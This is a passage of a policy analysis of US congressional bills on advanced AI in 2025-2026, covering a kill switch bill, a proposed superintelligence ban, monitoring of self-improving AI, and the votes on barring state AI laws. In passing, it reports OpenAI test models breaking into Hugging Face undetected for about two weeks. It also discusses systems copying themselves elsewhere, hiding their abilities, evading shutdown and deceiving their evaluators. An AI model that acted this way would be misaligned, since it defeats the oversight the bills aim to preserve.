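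Lieu and Moran introduced their bill on 23 July 2026, two days after OpenAI disclosed that its models had broken into Hugging Face. It would require developers of the most powerful AI systems to keep the technical ability to slow them down, suspend them or shut them off. The Secretary of Homeland Security could order a developer to do any of these after consulting the Commerce Secretary and the Director of National Intelligence.

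Politico's *House AI ‘kill switch’ bill unveiled as OpenAI hack raises alarms* (2026) reports that, according to its text, the bill would apply to companies earning at least $500 million a year from AI, and generally to models that took at least $100 million worth of computing power to develop. Events that could lead to an order include an AI system hiding its abilities or evading a shutdown, a loss of control, at least 10 deaths, and at least $100 million in economic damage. Fines could reach $20 million a day.

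Because two of those triggers can apply before anyone is hurt, the bill is better suited to loss of control than a law that requires an injury. A system that is evading shutdown may be much harder to stop later.

The government had already shut down two Anthropic models that summer over their hacking abilities. According to *Reps Lieu and Moran Introduce Bill to Require Kill Switch* (Office of Rep. Ted Lieu, 2026), the Commerce Department "had to awkwardly use an export law" to do it. The bill is therefore partly meant to give officials a power designed for such shutdowns. It would also require developers to report incidents and keep the records that investigators need.

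A shutdown switch is useful only if somebody knows when to press it. OpenAI took nearly two weeks to discover what its agents had been doing, according to the Office of Sen. Bernie Sanders' *Sanders, Casar to Introduce Legislation to Ban Artificial Superintelligence*. A switch on the developer's own machines also couldn't stop a system that had copied itself to somebody else's servers. Lieu's office presented the bill as a response to "a deployed AI model" going rogue, but the OpenAI models were still in testing, so people might dispute whether the shutdown power applied in a similar case.

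Another objection comes from abroad. Foreign governments were growing uneasy about how much control Washington had over AI systems their countries used, and Secretary of State Marco Rubio had asked American diplomats to push back on talk of a "kill switch", according to a Reuters report that Politico cited. If Homeland Security ordered a full shutdown, a German hospital that relied on an American model would lose it in the middle of the day. The bill's graduated responses, starting with a slowdown, would reduce this problem without removing it.

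Supporters presented the bill as good for business. Beall, who runs the AI Policy Network and testified at the June 2025 hearing, said that "brakes are the reason cars go fast". Connor Leahy of ControlAI, which campaigns against superintelligence, also backed the bill but said more work was needed on the risk of human extinction. Both can be right, because a switch that reassures customers today may fail on a more capable system.

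### The ban on superintelligence

Sanders and Casar announced the Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act on 3 September and released it on the 23rd. They presented it partly as a way to make companies keep their promises. OpenAI had said it would "halt further development" if it could no longer operate safely, and Meta and Anthropic had made similar commitments, but each company decided for itself when it had to stop.

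The bill would permanently ban superintelligence and temporarily pause the development of other advanced AI until a new Department of Artificial Intelligence had written safety rules. After the pause, companies would have to submit their plans before development and get final approval before public deployment, according to Roll Call's *AI ‘superintelligence’ ban proposed by Casar, Sanders* (2026).

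The permanent ban covers three kinds of system:

1. One that can match or exceed people across a broad range of tasks, or that someone could easily modify to do so.
2. One that can plan and carry out the disempowerment of humanity, including by overthrowing the US government.
3. One with any of six "superintelligence precursor characteristics", defined as traits that "could lead to" superintelligence.

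A system would have a precursor trait if it could, for example, automate or greatly accelerate AI research, help design nuclear, chemical or biological weapons, deceive humans, hack into computers by getting around restrictions, or modify its own functions. Nobody could develop, possess, fund or deploy a system with even one of these traits. Deploying would include using the system inside the company, which closes the gap that MIRI found in Hawley and Blumenthal's bill.

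People who broke the law could face up to 20 years in prison, which Sanders and Casar compared with the penalties for unlawfully developing nuclear weapons. Companies would face the "corporate death penalty", which usually means dissolving the business. The new department would supervise the destruction of any superintelligence built illegally.

### Would it ban the AI people already use?

Critics mainly object that the third part of the definition describes systems that already exist. Reason's *Bernie Sanders’ ‘superintelligence’ ban would criminalize today’s AI* (2026) took its best evidence from the sponsors' own press release. In it, Sanders and Casar said that today's models "can circumvent restrictions to hack into computers" and "can automate research to build smarter AI", both of which are on the definition's list of abilities.

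The first part, which would cover AGI, may have described an existing system before the bill's text was public. Axios reported that OpenAI released its Astra model on the day Sanders announced the bill, and that OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, said the model could be powerful enough to count as AGI.

In the trait about research, "automate" could be read narrowly to mean doing the whole process of AI research without people, which would exclude a model that only writes code and runs experiments for human researchers. But the alternative, "greatly accelerate", is much easier to meet. METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, estimated in November that Anthropic's models were improving on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as before, mostly because AI was helping with the research. A court could easily decide that doubling the speed is a great acceleration.

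The word "possess" makes the broad reading more serious. If a court accepted that reading, a graduate student who had downloaded an open model that can run machine-learning experiments by itself would possess a banned system on the day the ban took effect. Reason pointed out that the criminal penalties cover reckless violations as well as deliberate ones. Recklessness usually means ignoring a known risk, and the sponsors have said publicly that today's models have these abilities.

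Sanders and Casar might answer that the bill is meant to stop the leading companies' current work. That is consistent with the pause, but it is hard to reconcile with Casar's assurance that the bill would not pause all AI systems and his enthusiasm for medical breakthroughs. It also blurs the distinction between the bill's permanent and temporary parts. If today's best models already have a precursor trait, they fall under the permanent ban, and the department's safety rules could not legalize them.

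Under the bill, the department would supervise the removal of dangerous capabilities, so a company might keep its model if it could remove the banned traits. Removal would be very hard to prove for deception, since a model that was good at deceiving people might also deceive the people checking it. A simpler fix would be to limit the possession offence to the largest developers, which would exempt the student and still cover the companies the sponsors have in mind.

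### Why some of the worried stayed away

Gary Marcus, a cognitive scientist and frequent critic of AI companies, told the Senate in 2023 that the country needed an AI agency. In *The new Sanders-Casar Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act*, Marcus (2026) opposed the bill on the day Sanders announced it because he thought a permanent ban by one country went too far, though he could accept a temporary pause, even one lasting years.

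A permanent ban differs less from a long pause than it sounds, because a later Congress can repeal any law. The main difference is who has to act before AI development can restart. A pause ends when officials finish their rules, while a ban ends only if both chambers vote to lift it, which would usually take 60 votes in the Senate. Someone who thinks the danger may last for decades will want a ban, but someone who expects researchers to solve the problem will worry that Congress would be too slow to notice.

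The more serious difficulty is that the United States would be acting alone. Casar said that some people, including some in the industry, had objected to a compulsory pause at home without an international agreement. The bill would make such an agreement American policy, but the pause would take effect without one. Sanders pointed to Ronald Reagan's nuclear treaty with Mikhail Gorbachev. That treaty supports the view that rivals can reach a deal, but Reagan did not scrap his missiles before negotiating it.

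The Alliance for Secure AI, an advocacy group that had supported the Kill Switch Act in July, praised Sanders and Casar for taking superintelligence seriously but wanted "a more measured approach". Some employees of AI companies went further. Cappelletti (2026), in *Sen. Bernie Sanders unveils bill to ban artificial superintelligence*, quoted Swante Scholz, a Google DeepMind software engineer speaking for himself, who thought the current path would most likely lead to "an existential catastrophe for humanity". A researcher on OpenAI's safety staff also endorsed the bill. Cappelletti thought the bill was unlikely to pass in a Republican Congress that had struggled to agree on much milder rules.

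### What the new sponsors proposed

In late August 2026 two members with no known warning from 2025 introduced a bill about the same ability that comes first on Sanders and Casar's list. George Whitesides, a California Democrat, and Pat Harrigan, a North Carolina Republican, wanted the government to measure how far AI systems could do AI research on their own. (MeriTalk dated the press release to 29 August, while the Office of Rep. Pat Harrigan's *Congressman Pat Harrigan Co-Leads Bipartisan Bill to Track Self-Improving AI* (2026) is dated the 31st.)

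The U.S. House of Representatives' *Self-Improving AI Monitoring Act* (2026) would bar NIST from signing an agreement to test a company's model before release unless the company promised to disclose, on request, how much it had used AI to develop the model. That disclosure could include an estimate of how much of the work no human had reviewed. NIST would also have to test whether the model could do AI research by itself.

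The agreements are voluntary, and the bill has no penalties. A company that disliked the new condition could decline to sign. NIST could not then test its model, and the government would know less than before. The sponsors presumably expect companies to value the testing, or the good publicity, enough to accept the questions.

On 3 September, the same day Sanders and Casar announced their ban, Josh Gottheimer, a New Jersey Democrat, and Mike Lawler, a New York Republican, introduced the Stop Rogue AI Act. It would have NIST publish voluntary guidelines on deploying AI agents safely, Common Dreams reported.

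| Bill | Lead sponsors | If a company refuses to comply |
|---|---|---|
| Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act | Sanders, Casar | Prison terms and the "corporate death penalty" |
| AI Kill Switch Act | Lieu, Moran | Fines of up to $20 million a day |
| Self-Improving AI Monitoring Act | Whitesides, Harrigan | No testing agreement with NIST |
| Stop Rogue AI Act | Gottheimer, Lawler | Nothing |

### Who led?

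The members who spoke in 2025 were the first to introduce bills. Hawley introduced his ten months before the Hugging Face breach became public, and Sanders introduced his moratorium four months before. Sanders later wrote the most drastic of the four bills in the table.

The incidents of 2026 brought in new people. Of the eight lead sponsors in that table, only Sanders was in the 2025 count. Lieu and Moran had been interested for some time, and the other five have no known warning from that year. *Rep. Whitesides Introduces Bipartisan Bill to Reduce the Risk of Superintelligent AI*, from Whitesides' office, explains his bill by citing the breach and a July statement in which more than 1,300 employees of AI companies asked for ways to pace automated AI development.

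Lieu and Moran had almost certainly started drafting their bill before OpenAI disclosed the breach, though, because a bill with revenue thresholds and a scale of emergency powers takes more than two days to write. Moran had introduced a bill on reporting AI incidents the month before, evidently the one that PYMNTS's *House Republican Introduces Bill Requiring AI Firms to Report Serious Safety Incidents* (2026) covered on 25 June. The file containing Whitesides's bill has one date of 9 July and another in August, so work on it may also have begun before the disclosure. Obernolte and Trahan had also published a draft of their plan by then. They later introduced part of it as a bill requiring large developers to undergo independent audits and publish transparency reports, according to the Washington Examiner's *Bipartisan AI oversight bill introduced in House*.

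The clearest change was among Republicans. Moran, Harrigan and Lawler are not usually counted among the party's populists, as Hawley and Greene were, and each joined a Democrat on a bill. Bills seem to have needed milder terms to win this wider support, though the Kill Switch Act was an exception.

In November, Casar said that a "skinny bill" against recursive self-improvement (AI building better AI) should be a priority for the new Congress and might attract Republicans. Asked how it would work, he pointed to his existing bill with Sanders, which, according to Reason, uses the term "recursive self-improvement" once and never defines it. He will need a definition that covers an AI system designing its successor but not a programmer using AI to fix a bug.

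By early December 2026, members had proposed several major measures to regulate the most advanced AI, but none had become law. The only AI measure Steptoe had listed as enacted by June was the Take It Down Act of 2025, which deals with sexual images published without consent, including fakes.

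## The votes on barring state AI laws

In 2025, the members voted on whether to stop states from enforcing most of their AI laws for ten years. Republicans had put this moratorium into Trump's One Big Beautiful Bill, a package of tax and spending changes. The House passed the bill with the moratorium in it, and the Senate removed the moratorium. None of the members' own bills on superintelligence came to a vote that year.

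### One vote in the House

The clause took up about 450 words of a 1,037-page bill. According to Tuquero (2025), it barred states from enforcing any law "limiting, restricting, or otherwise regulating" AI models or automated decision systems, except laws that made AI easier to buy or use. Cruz said 50 different sets of state rules would make the United States "lose the AI race to China", and Obernolte made a similar argument. State legislators had filed more than 1,000 AI bills that year, but by June only 28 states had adopted any, for a total of about 75 measures.

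House leaders finished the text at 10:40 p.m. on 21 May, and members voted about eight hours later. The bill passed 215 to 214, with Greene voting yes. All 212 Democrats and two Republicans voted no, and another Republican voted "present", according to House Republican Cloakroom's *Wednesday May 21st 2025* (2025). Two more Republicans did not vote, according to The Western Journal's *House Passes 'Big Beautiful Bill' by Narrowest of Margins*.

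On 3 June she said that she had not known about the clause and would have voted no if she had. Her no vote would have made the count 214 to 215 and defeated the bill that morning. The bill might well have passed soon afterwards, because party leaders could have brought in the two absent Republicans.

Greene complained that the bill was very long and that its contents were still changing shortly before the vote, according to The New York Times' *After Muscling Their Bill Through the House, Some Republicans Have Regrets* (2025). She also said that nobody she knew of in either party had brought up the clause while the bill was going through the House, according to The Hill's *Greene says she’ll vote no on ‘big, beautiful bill’*. But Democrats had objected to it repeatedly during the debate. Lieu replied to her, "PRO TIP: It's helpful to read stuff before voting on it."

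### Cruz and Blackburn's compromise

Senate Republicans were using budget reconciliation, which lets a bill pass with a simple majority, but only if each part of it affects federal money. A flat ban on enforcing state laws would probably have failed that test. On 5 June Cruz's committee therefore tied the ban to a $42 billion programme of broadband grants, so that states would have to stop enforcing their AI laws to get the money. The Senate's parliamentarian, who rules on such questions, accepted this version. Greene called it a "POISON PILL" and a "dirty trick" (Caldwell, 2025, *‘Big, Beautiful Bill’ Could Be Killed by This Under-the-Radar Disagreement*).

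Cruz still needed more Republican votes, so he negotiated a milder version with Blackburn. The text, printed in the Congressional Record, cut the ban to five years and applied it only to states that accepted a share of $500 million in new money. It also exempted generally applicable laws on subjects such as child safety online, deceptive business practices and the use of a person's voice or likeness, the last of which matters to musicians in Blackburn's Tennessee.

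Shared equally among the 56 states and territories in the programme, $500 million comes to about $9 million each, which a state could easily turn down. But a state that took the new money and then enforced an AI law could also have put its existing grant at risk. These grants average about $750 million per state or territory. The Commerce Department could take back "grant funds" from such a state, and the text did not limit this to the new money.

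Maria Cantwell of Washington, the senior Democrat on Cruz's committee, thought the exemptions were nearly worthless because they covered only laws that put no "undue or disproportionate burden" on AI. In the Senate Commerce Committee's *Ranking Member Cantwell Says Blackburn-Cruz AI Moratorium Amendment Does Nothing to Protect*, she predicted that social media companies would claim any effort to stop them was such a burden. A company could have made that argument in court against almost any law it disliked.

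The compromise would not have protected state laws meant to keep AI under human control. For example, a law requiring developers to test whether a model resists being switched off would regulate AI specifically, so it would not be generally applicable, and states that took the money could not have enforced it.

Late on 30 June, Blackburn abandoned the deal, calling its language "unacceptable", according to News From The States. Woolf's *How MAGA learned to love AI safety* reports that Bannon and others had contacted her office in outrage.

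### Four in the morning

Shortly after 4 a.m. on 1 July, Cruz told the Senate that Trump had called the compromise "a terrific agreement" and that it would have passed easily. He blamed its collapse on opponents including China and California's governor, Gavin Newsom. He then withdrew it and suggested that the Senate remove the whole clause by voice vote, since many of his colleagues "would prefer not to vote on this matter". A voice vote does not record how each senator voted. Blackburn, who with Cantwell had introduced the amendment to remove the clause, asked for a roll call instead.

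The Senate voted 99–1 to remove the clause barring state AI laws. Thom Tillis, a North Carolina Republican, cast the only vote to keep it and did not speak before the vote. About eight hours later he voted against the whole bill, according to the Senate Daily Press Gallery's *Tuesday, July 1, 2025* (2025).

The Senate passed the bill without the clause by 51 votes to 50, with Vance breaking the tie. The House followed on 3 July by 218 to 214, and Trump signed it the next day. Greene voted yes again, as The Atlanta Journal-Constitution (2025) reported. This was consistent with her promise in June to vote no only if the clause was still there.

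| Member | Pass the bill with the clause (House, 22 May) | Remove the clause (Senate, 1 July) | Pass the bill without the clause |
|---|---|---|---|
| Greene | Yes | – | Yes |
| Foster, Beyer, Sherman | No | – | No |
| Hawley | – | Yes | Yes |
| Murphy, Sanders | – | Yes | No |
| *Outside the 2025 count* | | | |
| Lieu, Krishnamoorthi, Tokuda | No | – | No |
| Crawford, Westerman, Nathaniel Moran | Yes | – | Yes |
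| Blumenthal, Slotkin | – | Yes | No |
| Cruz, Blackburn, Ricketts, Rounds | – | Yes | Yes |

Only the middle column records a vote on AI alone. The full House never voted on the clause by itself, and in both chambers everyone in the table voted with their party on the whole bill. Foster, Beyer and Sherman joined every other House Democrat in opposing a package that also cut taxes and health spending, so their votes may have had nothing to do with AI.

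### The reasons they gave

Only Cruz and Blackburn spoke about the clause just before the Senate voted. Blackburn said the Senate had shown that it "cannot legislate on emerging technology". She said it had not passed an online privacy law or a bill against unauthorized digital copies of performers, while the states were protecting children and entertainers. In her office's statement that day, *Blackburn Leads Effort to Remove AI Moratorium from Big Beautiful Bill* (2025), she said the clause could have let technology companies keep exploiting "kids, creators, and conservatives".

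Cantwell talked about robocalls, deepfakes and self-driving cars in the Senate Commerce Committee's *Senate Strikes AI Moratorium from Budget Reconciliation Bill in Overwhelming 99-1 Vote*. The Republicans who broke with their party over the moratorium cited deepfakes, jobs and states' rights, according to The Markup.

Hawley, Murphy and Sanders gave no reasons for their votes in that debate. In his September speech, Hawley proposed letting states keep regulating AI until Congress decided what to do, which is consistent with his vote.

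Greene gave the most reasons. In her post on 3 June she objected mainly on behalf of the states, but added that even the experts "have no idea what it may be capable of", as quoted by the Washington Examiner (2025). The next day she gave the interview in which she mentioned AI killing everyone. By 1 July she was calling the clause "a gift to Big Tech and a disaster for American workers and states' rights", according to WMAL's *Rep. Greene*. After the vote she wrote, "Federalism is preserved and humans are safe for now." The second half reads like a joke, but it was the closest anyone quoted here came that day to mentioning uncontrolled AI.

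### Did fear of superintelligence move anyone?

The Senate voted 99 to 1 to remove the clause barring state AI laws. The three senators in the 2025 count all voted to remove it, but so did 96 of the other 97. The vote therefore can't show whether fear of AI affected how senators voted.

The 99 senators who voted at four in the morning to remove the moratorium included some who had wanted it. Cruz voted to remove his own clause. Ricketts and Rounds also voted to remove it, though both were keen to beat China, which was one of the main arguments for keeping it. Many of the 99 may simply have preferred to be on the winning side, since the clause was already lost and a vote to save it would have gained a senator nothing and given a future opponent material for an advertisement.

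The timing of the senators' statements also doesn't show that concern about superintelligence or extinction influenced their votes. Of the three, only Murphy had made a qualifying statement by the 1 July vote. Sanders and Hawley made theirs later, though they may already have been worried.

Cruz withdrew the compromise before it came to a vote. A vote on it would have been more revealing, because a senator who worried only about children and performers could have accepted it, while one who wanted states to be able to regulate runaway AI had a reason to reject it. Even that vote would have been hard to interpret, since Cantwell and Ed Markey, a Massachusetts Democrat, opposed the compromise on the grounds that it would not protect children.

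### The case for Hawley and Greene

The fight over the moratorium was closer than the Senate's 99-1 vote suggests. The moratorium was the top priority of companies including Microsoft and Meta, and the White House advisers David Sacks and Michael Kratsios supported it, according to Bloomberg Government's *Senate Votes 99-1 to Strip AI Provision From Trump’s Tax Bill* (2025). Some Republicans who helped stop it had objected weeks before it was safe to do so.

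The Senate had 53 Republicans and 47 senators on the Democratic side. An amendment fails on a tie, so removing the clause took 51 votes, including at least four Republicans. News From The States named three who were expected to oppose the moratorium: Hawley, Ron Johnson of Wisconsin and Jerry Moran of Kansas (not the Texas congressman Nathaniel Moran). Woolf adds Rand Paul of Kentucky, which makes four without counting Blackburn.

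The same numbers cast doubt on Cruz's claim that his compromise would have passed easily. Without those four Republicans, and with every Democrat against it, he had at most 49 votes. He needed 50 plus Vance's tie-breaking vote, so the new terms would have had to win back at least one of the four. They might have, but Beall of the AI Policy Network told Woolf that everyone "sort of realised that the votes weren't there".

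Chris MacKenzie of Americans for Responsible Innovation told Woolf that Hawley was "one of the first lawmakers" to say they had to defeat the proposal completely. MacKenzie's organization has an interest in praising an ally, but the first Republican to object does take most of the risk and make it easier for the next one to object.

Greene's influence was less direct because she had no vote in the Senate. Any change the Senate made would send the bill back to the House, where it had passed by a single vote, and she had said she would oppose it. Caldwell judged that the party's leaders probably needed her vote. Blackburn seems to have had such threats in mind. When she explained why the compromise had failed, she mentioned governors, state legislators and attorneys general, "and, of course, House Members who have expressed concern".

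Greene could not have defeated the bill alone, since it would still have passed 217 to 215 if she had switched her vote in July. If one more Republican had also switched, the bill would have failed on a tie. Her threat still mattered in June because nobody knew then what the final margin would be.

The clause also had opponents outside Congress. Sarah Huckabee Sanders, the Republican governor of Arkansas, and 16 other governors wrote to congressional leaders against it, as did 260 state lawmakers from both parties. The Markup also lists the Teamsters union, the NAACP and the National Association of Evangelicals as opponents. The clause might still have failed if only one of Hawley and Greene had opposed it, but it would have been harder to stop if neither had.

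Greene and Hawley, two of the members who voiced concern in 2025, therefore deserve some credit for helping to defeat the moratorium, but it is less clear that fear of superintelligence motivated them. Greene mentioned the danger but argued mostly from states' rights, and she might have fought just as hard against a similar clause on another subject. Hawley had a long-standing quarrel with technology companies, and his one sentence on superintelligence came two months after the vote.

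### Attempts to bring the moratorium back

The legal blog Inside Privacy reported in July that the moratorium would not become law "for now". Quinlan (2025) reported in *GOP lawmakers try again to preempt state enforcement of AI laws* that by 19 November Republicans were circulating new wording to block enforcement of state AI laws. They hoped to attach it to the annual defence bill, but the final text did not include it, so neither chamber had to vote on it.

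Trump then acted without Congress, signing an executive order on 11 December that directed the Justice Department to challenge state AI laws in court. The order also used broadband money to pressure states whose laws the administration considered too burdensome, much as Cruz's clause would have done.

Sanders had spoken against the plan for this order in the Senate three days earlier. In that speech he defended the states' right to regulate AI and warned about losing control of it, so this time that fear was at least part of the public argument.

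In 2026, proposals to override state AI laws began to include federal rules. Obernolte and Trahan's draft combined such rules with a three-year bar on state laws, according to Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (2026), although one safety group said it did too little about the "dangers of advanced AI". In September, Senate negotiators were working on a tougher draft, according to Stan's *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models* (2026). That draft would also have overridden state laws, but it would have given AI companies a duty of care (a legal obligation to take reasonable steps to avoid harm) and let the government block unsafe models.

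In 2025, a member who feared losing control of AI had good reason to oppose the moratorium, because it would have taken powers from the states without replacing them. The same member could reasonably vote for the later Senate draft, since a federal power to stop a dangerous model might be more useful than 50 sets of state rules. The negotiations stalled before members had to decide whether to support that draft.

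### No floor vote on superintelligence

No bill on superintelligence or loss of control is known to have had a floor vote in either chamber by early December 2026. In mid-September, John Kennedy, a Louisiana Republican, was about to introduce a kill switch bill in the Senate, and Sanders's and Hawley's bills were already public or forthcoming. None of the three had a timetable for a vote, according to Stanciuc (2026), *Sen.John Kennedy will introduce an AI kill switch bill on Wednesday*. By then, Hawley and Blumenthal had been waiting almost a year for a vote.
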